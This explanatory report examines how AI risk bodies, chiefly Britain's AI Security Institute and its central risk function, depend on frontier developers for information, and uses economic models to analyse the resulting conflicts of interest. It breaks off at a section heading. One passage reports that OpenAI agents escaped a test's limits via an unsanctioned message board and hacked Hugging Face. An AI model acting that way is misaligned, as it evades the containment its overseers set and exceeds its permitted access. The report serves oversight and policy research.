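# Conflict of interest when an AI risk body depends on technology companies for its information

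## What an AI risk body does and why it relies on the companies it watches

An AI risk body is a public body or team that identifies, measures and monitors the risks of artificial intelligence on behalf of a government, whether or not it can enforce rules. Britain, the United States, the European Union and the state of California each have at least one. These bodies keep registers of risks, test AI models, collect reports of incidents and advise ministers or officials. They focus much of their attention on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies hold most of the information a risk body needs about those models, and they stand to gain or lose from what they tell it.

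Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government team of more than 100 technical specialists. Part of its job is to judge whether a new model is dangerous, preferably before the public can use it. For this it depends on the developer, which holds the model, the results of its own safety tests and the records of anything the model did wrong in-house. The developer also picks the release date, which determines how long anyone else has to examine the model before release. In the second half of 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and an opposition leader raised the report with the prime minister in Parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On 12 October the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that after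 weeks of work with the developers and the US government AISI had kept its access to unreleased models and was testing the newest ones. In the same statement Narayan wrote that the government could not rely solely on the companies to assess the risks of their own technology. Yet AISI can check the companies' assessments only for as long as the companies agree to give it access.

AISI has voluntary access, which is access to models, staff or records that a company chooses to grant and can withdraw. The alternative is an information-gathering power, a legal power to require documents, answers or access, backed by penalties.

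### Conflict of interest and capture

A person or body has a conflict of interest when it has a stake that could bias a judgement it owes to others, even if the stake never does so. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict as soon as the company's case reaches her court, even if she rules against the company. Regulatory capture is an outcome in which a public body comes to serve the firms it oversees at the public's expense. Capture is much harder to show than a conflict because it requires evidence about the body's decisions and what it would have decided without the firms' influence, while a conflict can be identified from who depends on whom.

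Information capture is capture through what companies tell a body, withhold from it, flood it with or teach it to regard as important. Suppose a developer runs forty safety tests. It might send the body only the thirty-five good results, or send all forty with 6,000 pages of logs on the Friday before a Monday release. Or, over a couple of years of workshops and joint projects, the body's staff might come to think of danger as whatever those tests measure. In each case, officials could reach the wrong conclusion without taking a bribe or acting in bad faith.

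AISI has a conflict of interest, because it depends on developers for voluntary access and so has a stake in staying on good terms with them, but it isn't visibly captured. In late November 2026, its directors sent the prime minister a blunt warning, which AISI posted on its website (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, as reported in The Straits Times (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). A captured body would be unlikely to volunteer such a warning, but this is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because the warning is about safety methods in general and doesn't single out any developer. A wish to keep access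 would be most likely to soften the wording of a finding that one named model is unfit for release next month, since that would do serious harm to one company.

### What developers can see and outsiders cannot

According to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), in July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In that letter, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to such incidents. Hugging Face could at least have noticed the break-in itself, but if the agents had only used the message board, nobody outside OpenAI would have had anything to notice. The public would then have depended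 on the company's disclosure, meaning what it chose to tell the public or a risk body about a model, test, incident or plan. Three months later the government was still considering how companies might identify and report near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

Incidents are one of five kinds of information that a developer has and others mostly lack:

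- Training runs: what data went in, which abilities appeared at what point, which runs the company abandoned and why.
- Unreleased models, which a company may use in-house for months before anyone outside knows what they can do.
- Internal use, above all how much of its own research a company now hands to AI. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes two such figures. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay excluding shares, and Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development led by AI at 26 percent. Nobody outside those companies has the records to recompute either number.
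- Incidents and near misses that stay within the company's own systems.
- Safety test results, including the tests that the company ran and did not publish, and how hard its testers tried to make the model misbehave.

A few outsiders now see some of this. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, on terms the company has agreed to.

Everyone else works from the outside. They can question a released model as any customer can and read whatever the company publishes. They can count frauds, cyberattacks and complaints, and follow data-centre construction, job advertisements and court filings. They can also take apart open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses this last source, and reports on its website that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well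 on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. So a risk body with no access to any closed model would still learn roughly what the frontier could do in cyber attack and defence, about half a year late. It would be even further behind the developers, who have their models before release. It would also learn only about abilities, because testing an open Chinese model would not show what went wrong inside OpenAI in July.

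### The British central function

Britain began to build a central view of AI risk in March 2023, when its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a white paper (a formal statement of policy) called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers decided against a new AI regulator and left the technology to existing regulators, each in its own field. Somebody still had to watch for risks that cut across those fields. The government had proposed only a small coordinating layer a year earlier, and many respondents had argued for a stronger centre. The white paper therefore listed a set of central functions, to sit inside government at first. These included assessing and monitoring AI risks across the whole economy and scanning for new trends, "including by convening industry". Industry is the only group DSIT named in the item on scanning for trends. The centre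 was also to measure how far the new framework supported innovation, so one arrangement covered both AI risks and excessive caution from the beginning.

DSIT set up the team in the autumn of 2023 as the Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF). Its mission is to "continuously identify, assess and prepare for risks associated with AI", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer by the science minister Lord Vallance (2024). It brings together policymakers and AI experts and maintains the government's AI Risk Register, a list of individual risks to national security, the economy and society.

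In February 2024 the government published DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to the consultation on the white paper. Ministers announced that they had been recruiting a multidisciplinary team to assess and monitor risk across sectors, and that they would consult regulators, academics, civil society and industry on the register, which they intended as a single common reference on AI risk. A single reference is convenient, but mistakes in it do more harm. If a developer's account has skewed an entry, every department that plans from the register will plan with the same bias.

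In the same document, ministers accepted that AI would eventually require binding law in every country, "once understanding of risk has matured". The secretary of state noted in her foreword that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had all supported the British approach. Many academics and civil society groups backed it too, so the companies' support does not prove anything improper. But the developers hold much of the evidence the government needs to understand the risks, so a company that does not want the law has a reason to let that understanding mature slowly.

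Two ministerial answers in Parliament that same month partly show how much of CAIRF's work depends on developers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, DSIT minister Saqib Bhatti (2024) said that CAIRF carries out central risk assessment, monitors the risks on the register and works out which part of government owns each one. In a second answer, also headed *Artificial Intelligence*, Bhatti (2024) listed the factors the team would consider when deciding whether to add a risk to the register: model capabilities, adoption, release practices, use cases, actors, other vulnerabilities, and how far existing safeguards reduce the risk. Officials can study adoption, use cases and actors by looking at the economy and crime. They need the company, or someone it has given access, to learn about the capabilities of a model not yet on sale, the company's release plans and the strength of its safeguards.

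CAIRF has sources of its own. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to log the AI risks they find and share the log with CAIRF. These logs are a balancing input, meaning evidence from a source whose interests differ from those of the companies CAIRF watches. They cover AI that departments buy and use, so they will contain little about unreleased models.

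Outsiders cannot check the mix of sources, because the government does not appear to have published the register. The government had committed to start publishing it in spring 2024, according to an answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. After the change of government that summer, a peer asked what had happened to the plan. Vallance replied in December that ministers were considering how best to engage the public on AI risks, but gave no date. The register was still in use in February 2026, when the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told Parliament that it covered the full range of AI risks to the country, including scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system (Jarvis, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

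It is unclear where CAIRF sits now. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) reports that AI strategy and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, but does not mention CAIRF. In September ministers admitted that a "small number of policy areas" still had no home, according to Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026). As of early December the government does not appear to have announced CAIRF's new place. CAIRF may well have followed AI strategy to the Cabinet Office. However, Ball's *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026) reports that the business department received AI "adoption and preparedness", and a risk team could fit there too. This matters because the business department is also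 responsible for attracting AI investment.

### Where comparable bodies get their information

CAIRF assesses and coordinates. AISI and its counterparts abroad deal with the developers directly, and they do so on quite different terms.

| Body | What developers supply | On what terms | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models to test, some before release; joint research | By agreement | Its own tests of open-weight models; the national security community |
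| EU AI Office | Technical documents, risk assessments, reports of serious incidents | Legal duty under the EU's AI Act | Its own evaluations; alerts from a panel of independent scientists |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models to test; technical exchange | By agreement | Its own tests of open-weight models; other federal agencies |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Reports of critical safety incidents; summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Legal duty under the state's 2025 frontier AI law | Incident reports from the public |

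In all four cases the developer is the main source on its own unreleased models. A legal duty to answer is a large change because the company can no longer refuse, but the company still writes the answer. For example, an incident report that a company must by law send to the Californian office is still the company's own description of what happened, so the office needs another way to tell whether it is complete.

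### Three conflicts of interest

The company has a stake in what it discloses. A developer might find, ten days before a launch, that its model will help a user with a dangerous request one time in fifty. If it reports the result, it may have to delay the launch while a rival ships, and the report may later be used against it in a lawsuit. If it reruns the test with gentler questions, it may get a lower rate to report. A company may also exaggerate a danger, because a frightening model seems impressive or because it expects to cope with new rules more easily than its smaller competitors.

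An AI risk body has an interest in keeping its access to companies' models. AISI is useful to ministers, and attractive to the researchers it wants to hire, largely because it sees models that others do not. A public quarrel with a developer puts that access at risk, and everyone involved knows this even if nobody makes a threat. The effect could be small and hard to spot. The body might share a finding with the company but never publish it, avoid proposing a test the company would dislike, or change "serious" to "notable" in the last draft of a report. A body with information-gathering powers has less to fear from a quarrel, though it may still prefer voluntary cooperation to using those powers.

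Staff and advisers can also have personal stakes, such as shares, ties to past employers, or hopes of a future job. Onwurah's letter to Narayan gives an example from another public body. Matt Clifford, who chaired the research funding agency ARIA and had been the prime minister's adviser on AI, had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic and planned to stay on as chair. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". The Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) records that he had resigned by the following Monday.

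These conflicts are worth separating because they call for different remedies. A law compelling disclosure would not address an official's shareholding, and a strict rule on shareholdings would leave AISI just as dependent on Anthropic's goodwill. Even a body with full legal powers and staff with no conflicts of interest could receive a misleading test report.

The government's wish for AI investment affects all of them. In January 2026 two secretaries of state wrote to regulators that economic growth was a top priority and that regulation should actively support investment (Kendall and Kyle, 2026, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*). The government also describes AISI's work partly in terms of growth. According to a parliamentary answer from March, AISI works with the national security community "to ensure AI technology delivers on its potential for UK growth" (Narayan,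 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Often the same person or body is responsible for both growth and AI risk. DSIT had a junior minister responsible for AISI, AI regulation and "AI opportunities" together (UK government, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government*). The AI Taskforce that Burnham created in July is meant to unlock AI's potential for growth, and Narayan told Parliament in October that it was also leading the wider work on resilience to AI's risks. When Jade Leung stepped down as the prime minister's AI adviser, Narayan praised her both for building up AISI and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*).

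A company that is deciding where to put a data centre can more easily be unhelpful to the risk body, because ministers want the data centre. The body's leaders know that a row with the company will annoy their own minister, and officials who want promotion can see that ministers notice investment more than work on risk. But DSIT argued in 2023 that people will not use AI unless they trust it, and will not trust it unless somebody deals with the risks. If that is right, a government that wants growth should also want a risk body whose warnings people believe. However, the benefit of that trust arrives slowly and is spread across the whole economy, while an investment decision happens on a particular date and a minister can take credit for it.

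## What economic theory says about learning from an interested source

Since the early 1980s, economists have worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from someone who knows more and wants a different decision. Most studied lobbyists, sellers or utilities, but a developer that briefs a risk body is in much the same position. How much the body learns depends mainly on whether it can check the company's claims and whether anyone else has both the evidence and a reason to contradict them.

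### Advice that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out the standard model of unverifiable advice, usually called the Crawford-Sobel model. A sender knows something the receiver does not and sends a message about it, and the receiver then acts. Economists call the message cheap talk because it costs nothing to send and the receiver cannot check it. Both sides are rational, and the receiver knows how the sender's interests differ from its own and by how much.

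Suppose the risk from a new AI model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. Only the company knows the number. The risk body chooses a response on the same scale, where 0 means leaving the model alone and 1 means giving the strongest warning. The body wants its response to equal the risk, and the company wants the response to be 0.1 lower. The company would still want a substantial response of 0.5 to a risk of 0.6. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wanted.

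If the body believed whatever number the company reported, a company with a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5. The body would expect this and add 0.1 to every report. The company would then report 0.4, the body would add 0.2, and soon the body could no longer learn the risk from the reports.

A vaguer report can be credible. Let the company report only whether the risk is below or above some cut-off, *c*. If the body hears "below", its best response is the middle of that range, *c*/2. If it hears "above", its best response is (1 + *c*)/2. The company has no reason to mislead only if it is indifferent between the two responses when the risk is exactly *c*. Its preferred response at that point, *c* − 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between them:

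*c* − 0.1 = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2]

The solution is *c* = 0.7, with responses of 0.35 and 0.85. At a risk of 0.6 the company wants 0.5, which is closer to 0.35, so it truthfully reports "below". At a risk of 0.75 it wants 0.65. Neither message produces that response, but 0.85 is closer than 0.35, so it truthfully reports "above".

The body's mean squared error is then about 0.031. With no information it would always respond 0.5 and its error would be about 0.083, so this crude report removes nearly two-thirds of the error. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) analyse the opposite case, an adviser who wants a response 0.1 too high, and get a cut-off of 0.3 and the same mean squared error.

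In the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) derives the general rule that each category is narrower than the one below it by four times the gap in interests. With a gap of 0.1, three categories would need widths of 0.73, 0.33 and minus 0.07. A width cannot be negative, so the company cannot credibly offer a third category. With a gap of 0.25, even two categories would need widths of 1 and 0, so the company can convey nothing. The table applies the same rule to other gaps.

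| Gap between what the company and the body want | Most categories the company can credibly use | Body's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 (cut at 0.7) | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 (cut at 0.9) | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (nothing conveyed) | 0.083 |

In this model, a reassurance is less informative than an admission. A report of "below 0.7" covers most of the scale and can leave the body's estimate off by as much as 0.35, while a report of "above 0.7" can leave it off by at most 0.15.

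The company's bias does not lower the average response, because the body allows for it. The body responds 0.35 seven times in ten and 0.85 three times in ten, which averages 0.5, exactly the average risk. But the body loses precision, which hurts the company too. The company's expected loss is about 0.041, and it would be 0.01 if the company could bind itself to reporting the exact number. So a developer with a modest bias has a selfish reason to want outsiders to be able to check its claims.

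A credulous body that gave the company the response it wanted would be wrong by 0.1 nearly every time, a mean squared error of just under 0.01, compared with 0.031 for the suspicious body. This supports deference only if the gap between the response the company wants and the right one is small, and if a response that is too weak does no more harm than one that is equally too strong. Neither is safe to assume about a dangerous model, and a body that defers has no way of noticing if the gap grows.

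The theory has held up reasonably well. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repaired errors in the proof of the main theorem, which still stands. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) reports laboratory experiments in which people passed on less information as interests diverged, as the theory predicts, but told more of the truth than it predicts.

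A slightly unreliable channel can convey more information than a reliable one. Blume and colleagues add a small chance that a random message replaces the one the adviser sent. In the setting above, the body would then treat an alarm as a possible mistake and respond a little less strongly, so the company would be more willing to raise one. With a gap of 0.1 and one message in 126 replaced, three categories become possible and the error falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. With a gap between 0.25 and 0.5, where direct talk conveys nothing, noise lets some information through. An impartial go-between can achieve the same effect. However, the gain at 0.1 is under 3 percent, and a minister would probably struggle to defend a reporting system that scrambles messages on purpose.

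### Evidence that a company can withhold but not fake

A risk body can check some of what a developer sends, for example by rerunning a test on the model or comparing a log with the original, so not all of it is cheap talk. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a company may withhold information but cannot lie.

Sanford Grossman (1981) and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that when disclosures can be verified, all the information can come out without any law requiring it. Economists call this unravelling. Suppose a safety test grades models from 1 (safest) to 10, every grade is equally likely, and the body knows that each company has its grade. If the body assumed that a silent company had the average grade, 5.5, every company with a grade from 1 to 5 would publish. The silent companies would then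 have grades from 6 to 10, which average 8, so those with a 6 or a 7 would publish too. The average would then be 9, so the 8s would publish, and then the 9s. Only a company with a 10 would have nothing to gain by publishing, and the body could infer its grade from its silence.

In practice companies withhold a good deal of information. One reason, which the accounting theorist Ronald Dye gave in 1985, is that the audience may not know whether a company has the information at all. Suppose again that the risk is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but that only three companies in four have a test result, and the fourth never ran the test and cannot prove that it didn't. Companies with good results publish them, while those with bad results stay silent because the audience cannot distinguish them from companies that never tested.

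The cut-off settles at two-thirds. A quarter of all companies are silent because they have no result, and their risk averages 0.5. Another quarter are silent because their result is above two-thirds, and their risk averages 0.83. The body cannot tell these groups apart, so it treats silence as a risk of 0.67. A company with a result of 0.95 therefore prefers to stay silent, while one with 0.6 prefers to publish. Companies that never tested are also treated as a risk of 0.67, although their average is 0.5.

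If 96 percent of companies had a result, only those with results above 0.83 would hide them, or one tested company in six instead of one in three. This is a strong argument for a fixed list of tests with dates. A body that knows a developer ran forty tests, and has received thirty-five results, can assume the worst about the other five. If it doesn't know the total, thirty-five good results look like a clean record.

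Unravelling also fails when the body cannot verify the claim. "Our testers found no dangerous behaviour" may be true, but its meaning depends on how hard the testers tried, which an outsider may be unable to tell. Such a statement is closer to cheap talk than to a test grade. Kartik's paper covers the cases between these two extremes, where lying is possible but costly. Penalties for false statements would make a developer's claims more like verifiable ones, provided that somebody can show the statements were false.

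Both of the models so far assume that the body knows what the company wants. Declaring interests could provide that knowledge, but *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) shows that it can also backfire. In the paper's model, a seller decides how much to disclose about a product's value to a buyer who doesn't know how profitable the sale would be. The seller discloses information partly to steer buyers towards the more profitable products. If buyers can see the profits, steering no longer works and the seller may disclose less. Similarly, a consultant to a risk body who also works for one developer might, after declaring the tie, stop volunteering information about rival models, including some that was true and useful. A register of interests therefore can't replace the evidence, though the result doesn't make secrecy a good policy.

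### Sources with opposed interests

Courts deal with biased sources by hearing from both sides. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when this works. If the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and the parties' preferences, competition between sources may be unnecessary, because unravelling leads even a single source to disclose what it knows. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough, though it can make up for naivety when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

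A body may believe whatever evidence it sees and never consider what is missing. If the true risk is 0.7 and the developer shows the body only the evidence that points to 0.4, a group that wants a stronger response gains by producing the rest. If that group showed only the alarming evidence and pushed the body's estimate above 0.7, the developer would supply the reassuring evidence. Whenever the estimate is wrong, one of the two gains by correcting it, so the body can settle only on the true risk.

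The argument assumes that both sides can see the evidence. A consumer group can examine a model on sale, but not a training run or an incident inside the company. If the body invites the group to a consultation, it adds a participant whose interests oppose the company's but who lacks the information to challenge the company's account of those internal events.

The argument also assumes that nobody can lie. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision-maker can rely on two well-informed parties who oppose each other when misreporting is prohibitively expensive, but that in many situations one of them can misreport at a reasonable cost.

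Adding sources can even do harm. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that the effect depends on which actions are costly. When hiding or falsifying information is costly, one party's openness can encourage the other's. When disclosing is costly, each party may leave it to the other, and an additional source or better outside information can leave the decision-maker worse off. This implies that a risk body should make concealment costly and reporting easy, for example by not requiring a 300-page form.

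The two sides will rarely be equally matched, either. *Searching for Evidence* (Kusterer and Wambach, 2019) models two opposed parties who pay to search for evidence on several aspects of a question. If one party has more at stake, limiting the number of admissible aspects can increase the total amount of searching and balance it better between the parties. A developer with billions at stake can commission studies on twenty aspects of a model's safety, while a charity might manage two. If the body announced in advance which four aspects it would base its decision on, the charity would have a better chance of keeping up.

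Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave a different reason for dividing the work, based on effort. Suppose one official must look for evidence both for and against releasing a model, and her reward depends only on the final decision. Strong evidence on one side produces a clear decision and some credit. If she then finds strong evidence on the other side, the two cancel out and the outcome is "more study needed", the same as if she had found nothing. She is better off stopping early or hiding the second set of evidence. Two officials, each responsible for one side, do not have this problem, because neither can win without making their own case. The drawback is that each will be tempted to hide evidence that hurts their case, but the other has a reason to look for it. A risk body could apply this without any outside group by assigning one of its own teams to argue against release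 and judging that team on how well it does so.

A risk body should listen to rival developers about a flaw in one company's product, because they have the expertise and their interests conflict. OpenAI, for example, would presumably be willing to point out a flaw in an Anthropic model. But every developer gains if officials think that frontier AI in general is less risky than it is, because they would all face the same rules. If every company wants the body's response to be 0.1 below the truth, none of them has a reason to correct the others on a weakness that all their models share. Five briefings that agree could then be no more informative than one, and the body might mistake the agreement for confirmation.

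Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, are more pessimistic. In their model, a regulator decides whether to approve an innovation when the firms developing it hold the information about its effects. Competition between the firms makes it harder for the regulator to get that information, and the more firms there are, the less likely the regulator is to be persuaded to approve. The regulator can at least protect itself by refusing approval, but a body like Britain's AI Security Institute is left with the poorer information and has no power to refuse.

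### An illustration: voluntary access as a repeated bargain

All these models assume that the body honestly interprets what it receives. But a body whose access is voluntary could lose that access because of what it publishes. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this risk might affect the body.

Each year of access to a developer's unreleased models is worth 10 points to the body. The body values next year's points at 80 percent of this year's, the year after's at 64 percent, and so on. All future access is therefore worth 8 + 6.4 + 5.12 and so on, which adds up to 40. The body has just found something bad about a model. Publishing would bring a one-off benefit of *B* points and would raise the chance that the company ends access for good by *q*. The body publishes only if

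*B* > *q* × 40

If *q* is one-half, the expected loss is 20 points. The body publishes a finding worth 25 and withholds one worth 15. In practice the body has to guess at *q*. Here is what happens to the 15-point finding under other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Expected loss from publishing | The 15-point finding |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access, retaliation quite likely (*q* = 0.5) | 20 | Withheld |
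| Voluntary access, retaliation unlikely (*q* = 0.1) | 4 | Published |
| Law restores any lost access after one year (*q* = 0.5) | 4 | Published |
| Law guarantees access | 0 | Published |

If its access is guaranteed, the body publishes every finding worth publishing, including small ones it would withhold if publishing meant a loss of even 4 points.

A body that gives more weight to the future has more reason to withhold findings. If it valued next year's points at 90 percent of this year's, future access would be worth 90 points and the expected loss would be 45, so it would withhold findings it now publishes. It would also withhold them if its access improved. Successful bodies with long-standing relationships may have the most to protect.

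Withholding a finding isn't always wrong. If the body uses its access to get dangerous faults fixed quietly, giving up 15 points today to protect 20 might be a good deal for the public. But access is worth more to the body than to the public, because it also brings the body prestige and recruits. Suppose a year's access is worth only 4 points to the public. All future access is then worth 16 points to them, and the expected loss from publishing is 8, so the public would want to see the 15-point finding. The body has a conflict of interest because it values a year's access at 10 points, so it withholds the finding. Its staff could believe throughout that they were being responsible.

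The company's threat to leave may be empty, though. Suppose outside testing gives the company free expertise and credibility worth 6 points a year, and each harsh publication does it 30 points of harm. If it expects one harsh publication every ten years, it loses an average of 3 points a year and will stay, even if it hints otherwise. If it expects three, it loses 9 points a year and will leave. So a body with voluntary access can be somewhat frank, but it has to guess how frank it can be before the company leaves.

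A rule that the body must publish every result on a fixed date would also help, because it would leave the company no decisions about publication to influence. The company could still decline to take part from the start if it expected to lose more than 6 points a year from the publications.

Guaranteed access means a legal power to gather information. *Seeking Truth for Power*, by Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, begins with the US Supreme Court's 1950 description of such a power as one to get information from those who can best give it and are "most interested in not doing so". But a law rarely guarantees everything. A company can answer slowly, send a junior engineer to the meeting, or supply the logs in an awkward format. If the law secured 80 percent of the value of access and the rest depended on goodwill, publishing would still put 0.5 × 0.2 × 40 = 4 points at risk. A company that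 cannot refuse access also has more reason to hide things before the inspectors arrive.

### Audits and penalties

A company gains by hiding a bad result if the benefit exceeds the punishment it expects. To deter it, three numbers multiplied together have to exceed its gain:

chance of an audit × chance that the audit finds the concealment × penalty > gain from concealment

Suppose that hiding a bad test result lets a developer launch on time, which is worth £50 million. The body audits one release in four, and its auditors would find the hidden result 40 percent of the time. The developer then has a one in ten chance of being caught, so the penalty has to exceed £500 million to deter it. A fine of £100 million would have an expected cost of only £10 million, so hiding the result would still be profitable. If evaluators examined every release and found 80 percent of hidden results, any penalty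 above £62.5 million would be enough.

Because the numbers are multiplied together, the result is small if any one of them is very small. A huge fine has no effect if the auditors cannot read the training logs. Where access is voluntary, there may be no legal penalty, and the only deterrent is the damage to the company's reputation if the truth comes out.

Auditors also have to be paid in a way that keeps them alert. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this problem for regulatory markets, a proposal in which governments license private regulators and AI companies must hire one. In the model, a private regulator chooses whether to invest in good detection methods, and the companies see its choice before deciding how careful to be. If detection is good enough, careless companies become careful.

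In the model, paying these regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails because good detection frightens companies into behaving. Regulators then have nobody to catch and no bounties to cover the cost of detection, so they stop investing in it, and the companies notice and become careless again. Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government always pays the regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. This works better in the model, but the government needs good information of its own to tell what the regulator should have detected, and it was short of such information to begin with. How real auditors behave when someone else selects and pays them has to be tested by experiment.

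Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, offers a partial solution. A body can deter bad behaviour without learning the truth, as long as good evidence is cheaper to produce for those who behaved well. Suppose a developer must submit a full record of its safety testing or pay £10 million. A careful developer kept the record during testing and spends £1 million submitting it. A careless one would have to spend £5 million to fake one convincingly. Both submit a record, and the body can't tell which is genuine, but the careless developer has spent £4 million more. That is enough to deter any developer that would have saved less than £4 million by skipping the tests. This approach would suit a risk body with few technical staff. However, it would be of little use for learning how dangerous a particular model is, and the extra £4 million is small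 compared with the £50 million gain in the earlier example.

### When the supervisor and the company collude

George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire their own regulation and run it for their own benefit. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, uses this argument to oppose special laws for AI, on the grounds that the largest technology companies would shape them. Stigler's thesis does not explain how industries gain this control, and Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, supplied a mechanism based on information.

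Their model has three levels, with Congress at the top, a regulatory agency below it and a firm at the bottom. The firm knows whether its costs are low. If Congress doesn't know, it has to allow the firm generous terms, and a low-cost firm keeps the difference. The agency's job is to find out, and sometimes it obtains proof that costs are low, which it can pass on or hide but cannot invent. The firm will therefore offer the agency anything up to the value of the secret to hide the proof. Congress can respond by making it worth more to the agency to report the proof than to hide it, or by giving the firm less to gain from the secret.

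For a developer, the secret might be a finding that would stop a £50 million launch. Even if each pound the company spends on future jobs, research grants or flattering invitations is worth only 20p to the officials who receive it, the company could offer them the equivalent of £10 million. No civil service bonus can match that, so the government would do better to reduce what the company stands to lose. If a bad finding led to a two-week repair period costing £5 million instead of a cancelled launch, the most the company could usefully offer would be worth £1 million to the officials.

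The published version, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), includes this remedy and also finds that an interest group has more power when it benefits from politicians' ignorance than when it benefits from their being informed. This is because an agency can always hide a finding but cannot produce one that does not exist. The body can therefore easily help developers who want a risk to go unnoticed, but it may not have the evidence that a safety group asks for.

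Even if nobody is paid, a small team with a deadline can accept the company's own test results and give ministers the report they were expecting. This saves the team months of work and lets the company keep its secret. An actual deal raises the question of why a company would honour a promise of a job years later. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) treats the relationship as a continuing one, in which a firm can win leniency with promised jobs or direct bribes.

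Laffont and Tirole's companion paper, *The Politics of Government Decision Making: Regulatory Institutions*, adds advocacy groups as a third party. The regulator may identify with the industry, but the groups can get its proposed rule changed at a public hearing. How much this helps depends on how effective the groups are as watchdogs, which for AI again depends on what they can see.

This theory conflicts with the simple version of deterrence. If audits are rare and weak, the penalty in the earlier example has to exceed £500 million. An auditor who finds the hidden result can then save the company £500 million by keeping quiet, and at 20p in the pound the company could offer that auditor favours worth £100 million. If audits are frequent and skilful, a penalty of just over £62.5 million is enough, and the company could offer favours worth at most about £12.5 million. Governments that worry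 about capture should therefore spend on auditors before they raise fines.

### What each model recommends

The safeguards differ because each model assumes away a different part of the problem.

| Model | Safeguard that should work | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable advice (Sobel and Crawford) | Bring the company's interests closer to the public's; treat reassurances as vague | The body knows the size and direction of the company's bias |
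| Verifiable disclosure (Milgrom; Dye) | Fix a list of tests and dates, and assume the worst about gaps | The body knows which results exist and can check that they are genuine |
| Opposed parties (Milgrom and Roberts) | Hear from someone who loses if the body underestimates the risk | That party can see the same evidence, and lying is very costly |
| Advocates (Dewatripont and Tirole) | Give separate teams the cases for and against release | The body judges each team on its own case, and both teams can investigate |
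| Repeated bargain over access | Guarantee access by law, or publish everything on a fixed date | The company cannot quietly make the access worse, or walk away from the publication rule |
| Audit and penalty | Raise the audit rate and the auditors' skill, then the penalty | Auditors can find what the company hid, and someone pays them to keep looking |
| Collusion (Laffont and Tirole) | Reduce what the company stands to lose from any one finding; reward officials who report | Officials can hide evidence but cannot invent it |

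## Experiments and measured effects of changing who supplies the information

According to economic theory, a source with a stake in the outcome has a reason to shade its reports, but the theory doesn't show how much real auditors or officials do so. To find out, researchers have to measure the same thing twice, once through the interested source and once without it. They have done this for factory emissions, city air, drug trials and bank ratings. None of them studied AI companies, so applying their results to an AI risk body requires some care.

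### Who picks and pays the auditor

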